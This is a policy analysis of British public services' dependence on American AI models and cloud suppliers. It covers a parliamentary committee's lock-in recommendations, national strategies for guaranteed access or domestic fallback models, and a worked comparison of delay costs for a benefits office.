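British MPs have examined the same problem in large contracts. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's June 2026 report treats lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier, as one of four barriers to modernising government. Its main example is Palantir, which supplies the NHS's Federated Data Platform for connecting hospitals' data. The committee argues that the government should "retain the ability to pick and choose individual suppliers", as quoted in the Good Law Project's *MPs call for government to kick Palantir out of the NHS*.

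The most concrete recommendation is for an exit plan. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the government to use the February 2027 break clause in its Palantir contract and to publish, by the end of 2026, a fully costed plan for leaving. The plan would be useful even if the government stayed, because without one Palantir knows that its customer would struggle to leave, and the break clause loses much of its value in negotiations.

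The report also criticises a ten-year, £472 million contract that HM Revenue & Customs gave AWS in March 2026, for which AWS was the only bidder. At the current rate of model retirements, the tax authority could change models about ten times during that contract while staying with the same cloud company. The choice of models on Bedrock is useful, but it doesn't help if the problem is with AWS itself.

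The committee also recommended a strategy to end lock-in, with targets for using a wider range of suppliers and quarterly progress reports. It asked for a public dashboard of cloud contracts showing their value, licensing terms and break clauses. Officials could use the dashboard to see when each department could leave its cloud company, but it would not cover AI models unless someone added them.

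The government's reply was mixed, according to the renamed Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (October 2026). The government agreed to write a strategy to end lock-in through more in-house skills and greater use of open standards. It neither promised to use the Palantir break clause nor ruled it out. It also said its financial systems could not produce yearly figures for each department's digital spending.

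Open standards help most with data, since a department that stores its records in a common format can hand them to another supplier. They help less with models, because a prompt tuned for Claude may work badly on GPT even if both accept requests in the same format. They can also limit what a service can do. The GOV.UK Chat team switched from Bedrock's common interface to Anthropic's own software because the common interface lacked features the team needed. Keeping it would have made the chatbot easier to move, but the chatbot would have been worse, at least for a while.

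When the report came out, Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, told Computer Weekly he would be surprised if more than a handful of its recommendations became policy. The government has since abolished DSIT, the department behind the Playbook, and the committee complains that it is unclear who now leads the work.

Someone would also have to check the exit plans. MPs found that only 15 of the 6,000 staff in the government's commercial function managed technology suppliers full time, according to Civil Service World's *MPs ‘must wait’ for answers to concerns about departments’ tech procurement*. If 200 services each submitted a plan and the results of a yearly drill, each of those 15 people would have to check the plans and results from about 13 services, on top of managing suppliers.

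## National strategies: guaranteed access, diversification or domestic models

Careful exit plans for 200 services would achieve little if every main and backup model were American and the US government restricted them all. A council can't negotiate access with the US government, so national governments have to manage this risk. They have paid it much more attention since June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 worldwide.

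IPPR's *Locked in*, a November 2026 report from a London think tank, describes two camps in Britain. One argues that the country can't compete and should accept dependence on the best terms it can negotiate. The other wants Britain to rely on other countries as well as the United States and to build technology that others depend on. People in either camp could accept a narrower proposal, to run domestic models for essential functions only.

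Under the British government's "own-collaborate-access" framework for critical technologies, Britain can own a technology, develop it with other countries, or secure access to somebody else's. The framework dates from the previous Conservative government, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

### Britain's response

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Science diplomacy* (2026), published on 7 July, that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for technology, as quoted in Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Two days later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told MPs that the American restrictions had proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation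 and technology Committee* (2026).

Onwurah asked the government to define technological sovereignty, identify the main dependencies in its supply chains, and use the results to guide procurement. She also complained that ministers apply the own-collaborate-access framework at too high a level to influence decisions. If a minister decides that Britain should "access" frontier models, for example, the benefits office still does not know whether it needs a second model.

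She saw little reason for secrecy, because China and Russia probably know Britain's weaknesses already, and British companies need to know which technologies the government wants to buy domestically. This is a good reason to publish the government's aims, but a weaker one for publishing a list of services that have no fallback.

In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had asked for an urgent assessment of how losing frontier models would affect Britain's economy and security. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was to finish it within weeks, according to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026), a company blog post about the FT's story. The government does not appear to have published a result. Any figure for public services would be little more than a guess, because nobody in central government tracked which models departments use,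 according to ministers in November.

The main spending commitment is the £1.1 billion *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). The government published it on 8 June, four days before the American order and a month before the committee's report, so it can't have been a response to either. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* wrongly presents it as coming after the MPs' warning.

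The UK government plans to put £750 million into a national AI supercomputer, according to *A decisive shift to power British AI*. That includes £400 million for chips, of which £150 million is a promise to buy novel designs from start-ups and British firms. A new investment fund, led by the Silicon Valley investors Playground Global, will receive up to £150 million.

If an ordinary AI chip costs £30,000, including its share of the server, the £250 million not set aside for novel designs would buy about 8,300 chips. Colossus 1, one of the sites where Anthropic rents computers, has over 220,000. A rival to the newest Claude would be hard to train on the British machine, but it could run about 500 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, at 16 chips each. That could make it a useful fallback for public services if the government reserved part of it and kept a suitable model loaded.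 Without a reservation, the benefits office would have to compete with researchers for the machine during an emergency.

### European moves away from American suppliers

European governments were worried about American suppliers well before June 2026. A year earlier, Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. The European Commission opened market investigations into cloud computing in November 2025.

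The Senate asked about confidentiality. According to Chatham House, a foreign-affairs institute, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Measures that protect the secrecy of data may not help prevent a service from being interrupted.

France has started to replace some American products with domestic ones. In January 2026 its government announced that civil servants would move from Microsoft Teams and Zoom to Visio, a state-built video-meeting tool, by 2027. The same month, the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral, a French AI company, on infrastructure under French control. Of these two measures, only the Mistral agreement reduces dependence on American AI models.

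The EU has also proposed a wider Tech Sovereignty package, which could affect Britain. techUK's *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership* (2026) argues that the EU risks treating a supplier's nationality as a substitute for trust, and estimates that shutting Britain out would cost its economy up to £22.34 billion over five years. That figure is the top of the range, and techUK represents technology companies, but a British plan to rely on European partners still has to allow for the possibility that the EU will classify British suppliers as foreign.

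### Negotiating access

The strongest argument for accepting dependence is that the best models are American and public services can use them today. If a government spends five years building a substitute, its caseworkers have worse tools in the meantime. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* predicts that economies of scale will keep frontier development in the hands of a few companies or countries, and warns that countries slow to adopt AI will lose influence.

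Britain has already tried to secure access through agreements with companies. In October 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere would "ensure resilient access" to their models, according to Parallel Parliament. Eight months later Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in Britain, because an American company has to obey an American order even when it has an agreement with the British government.

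The University of Surrey therefore recommends negotiating guarantees between governments, and recording the loss of frontier AI in national risk registers and procurement terms. A guarantee from Washington would come from the government that can restrict access, but Britain may not be able to get one. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says that a technology deal between the two countries is reportedly on hold, and that the White House seems to have imposed the summer's restrictions at its sole discretion. IPPR reports that the US has also asked AI companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute.

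Britain would have a better chance of securing guaranteed access to frontier models if it had something to offer or withhold. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that the government's new taskforce should seek that leverage, and should have power over departments that obstruct its work and a say in what the Foreign Office asks for in negotiations.

Even if Washington intended to honour a guarantee of access, the provider would need a technical way to apply it. An exemption for British public services would have failed in June because Anthropic had no quick way to tell its users apart. The two governments could address this by agreeing in advance on a list of protected accounts, such as those that GOV.UK Chat and Work Hub use to access Claude.

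The benefits office would probably not be on that list, because it uses its model through a vendor's account that may also serve shops and law firms. Britain would have to trace its hidden dependencies before it could ask anyone to protect them.

### Pooling with allies

IPPR concludes that Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint on its own, even with ambitious reform. A chokepoint is something others need and can't get elsewhere, such as the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. IPPR takes a middle position, in which Britain manages its dependence on American models by working with other middle powers until the group is indispensable.

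The first half of this argument is convincing. Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School. American private investment in AI reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, according to figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. The whole British hardware plan is worth about 0.5% of that, though it covers only public spending on one part of the industry.

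The argument that a group could protect its public services by becoming indispensable is less convincing. A government can cut off a model in hours, as Fable 5's users discovered. If the Netherlands responded by halting sales of chip-printing machines, American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, and the shortage might take a year or more to affect them. The threat could discourage Washington from a deliberate cut-off, but it wouldn't restore a service that had already lost its model. It might not have deterred the June order either, since officials were worried about a security flaw, not trying to pressure Britain.

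A group also has to act together, and each member would have to accept the losses from withholding its own product, perhaps to restore a service that only one of them needed back. Britain might contribute its expertise in testing models. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other countries took an interest after the AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's Mythos model. But the institute can't test new models that American companies keep from it.

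Some researchers want the allies to build a model as well as bargain. The Oxford Martin School proposes a consortium with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests sharing the first, most general stage of training. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, because it includes people such as a French researcher who has spent ten years in California.

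A consortium would need years to agree on funding, build data centres and train a model. It might well give public services a good alternative in the 2030s, but a service that could lose its model next year needs a backup that already exists. Governments could diversify sooner by buying from Cohere or Mistral now and testing their models as backups. If an American order cut off access to American models, Cohere's and Mistral's models would still be available, unless they ran on an American cloud that also had to comply.

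### Domestic models

In *UK Sovereign AI*, the University of Bristol argues for domestic AI because "someone else holds the off switch" if a country rents its AI from abroad. Much of the British campaign, however, is about growth. Woollacott (2026), in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*, reports that the trade body UKAI wants a single plan for AI sovereignty. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, reports a call for urgent investment in British firms. Such investment might create jobs and tax revenue without giving the benefits office a fallback, since a successful British start-up can build its product on Claude.

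Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that countries such as Germany and Japan should build their own models as an "always-on fallback" and keep using American ones for the best results. *The Moonshot*, by Leicht, takes the opposing view that a truly sovereign strategy means competing at the frontier with methods known to work, and that anything less is "sovereignty theatre". Leicht has criticised the idea that every country needs its own frontier model, but thinks evidence is accumulating for the pessimistic premises behind it.

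Both can be right because they address different goals. Keeping existing services running is a much smaller goal than matching Anthropic, and a medium-sized country can probably achieve it with an open-weight model trained by someone else.

Such a model still depends on foreign technology. To serve as a fallback against an American order, it must run on computers that British staff can operate without an American cloud company's software or permission. The chips would also be foreign, but those already installed would keep working after an export ban, giving the government perhaps a few years to replace them before they wore out. Chatham House notes that open models can also leave a country dependent on their developers. For a fallback, this mostly means relying on them for the next version.

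The table compares what each approach would do about the main ways of losing a model.

| Event | Negotiated access | Models from several countries | Model on government-run computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order against American models | Protected if Washington keeps its word and the provider can identify the users | Non-American models continue, unless hosted by an American cloud | Continues |
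| Outage at a provider or cloud | No protection | Protected if the models share no cloud or gateway | Continues, but has outages of its own |
| Retirement of a version | Longer notice, if negotiated | Another model is available, after testing | The office decides when to change |
| Ban on chip exports | Protected only if the agreement covers chips | Capacity may shrink over several years | Capacity shrinks over several years |

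### The cost of using a weaker model every day

A government could go further and require essential services to use a domestic model all the time. This would remove the need to switch models in an emergency, but if the domestic model is less accurate, claimants would face more errors even when there is no emergency.

The benefits office can compare the options by counting letter-days, where one letter-day is one letter delayed by one working day. Suppose that:

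- the office receives a million letters a year, 4,000 on each of 250 working days
- the domestic model mislabels 3% of letters and the American one 2%
- a mislabelled letter takes five extra working days to reach the right person
- there is a 10% chance each year that the office loses all American models
- without any model, two clerks sort 800 letters a day, and the other 3,200 wait until a model is available again

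Everyday use of the domestic model misdirects an extra 10,000 letters a year, which adds 50,000 letter-days of delay whether or not anyone cuts off the American models.

If the office has only the American model and loses access to it for 12 working days, 38,400 letters wait an average of six days each, a total delay of 230,400 letter-days. If the chance of this is 10% a year, the expected delay is 23,040 letter-days a year. A six-month withdrawal is far worse because more letters wait and each waits longer.

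| Arrangement | Expected letter-days a year, 12-day loss | Expected letter-days a year, six-month loss |
|---|---|---|
| American model, no fallback | 23,040 | 2,500,000 |
| Domestic model every day | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| American model, domestic model on standby | 240 | 2,500 |

If cut-offs last about as long as the one in June 2026, using the domestic model every day does less harm than having no fallback only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above about 22%. If they last six months, a chance of 0.2% is enough to justify it. These figures are break-even points, not forecasts. Washington has never withdrawn an established model from British public services, so there is no good basis for the 10%, and the likely length of a withdrawal is just as uncertain.

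The standby does best in both columns because the office uses the weaker model only when it has to. It would still do best if the switch always failed and engineers needed five working days to repair it. Each withdrawal would then add another 40,000 letter-days, or 4,000 a year on average. Sending the domestic model 2% of the letters all year, to make sure it still works, would add only 1,000 letter-days a year.

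The table leaves out financial costs. If the standby cost the office £20,000 a year, it would pay about 88p for each letter-day it avoided in the 12-day case, and less than a penny in the six-month case. The comparison also counts all delays equally, although a week's delay matters much more to a tenant facing eviction than to someone reporting a new phone number. The one-point difference in accuracy is an assumption. If the office's test letters showed no difference, it could use the domestic model every day without any loss of accuracy for claimants.

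*Sovereignty by design* (Feeney, 2026) proposes setting security and privacy requirements according to how sensitive each system is, rather than imposing the same rules on every service. For continuity, the better test is how soon people would come to harm without the system. Software that plans routes for gritting lorries may contain no secrets, but it needs a backup on an icy night. A tool that summarises confidential policy papers needs strong security, but if it failed, its users could read the papers themselves for a week.
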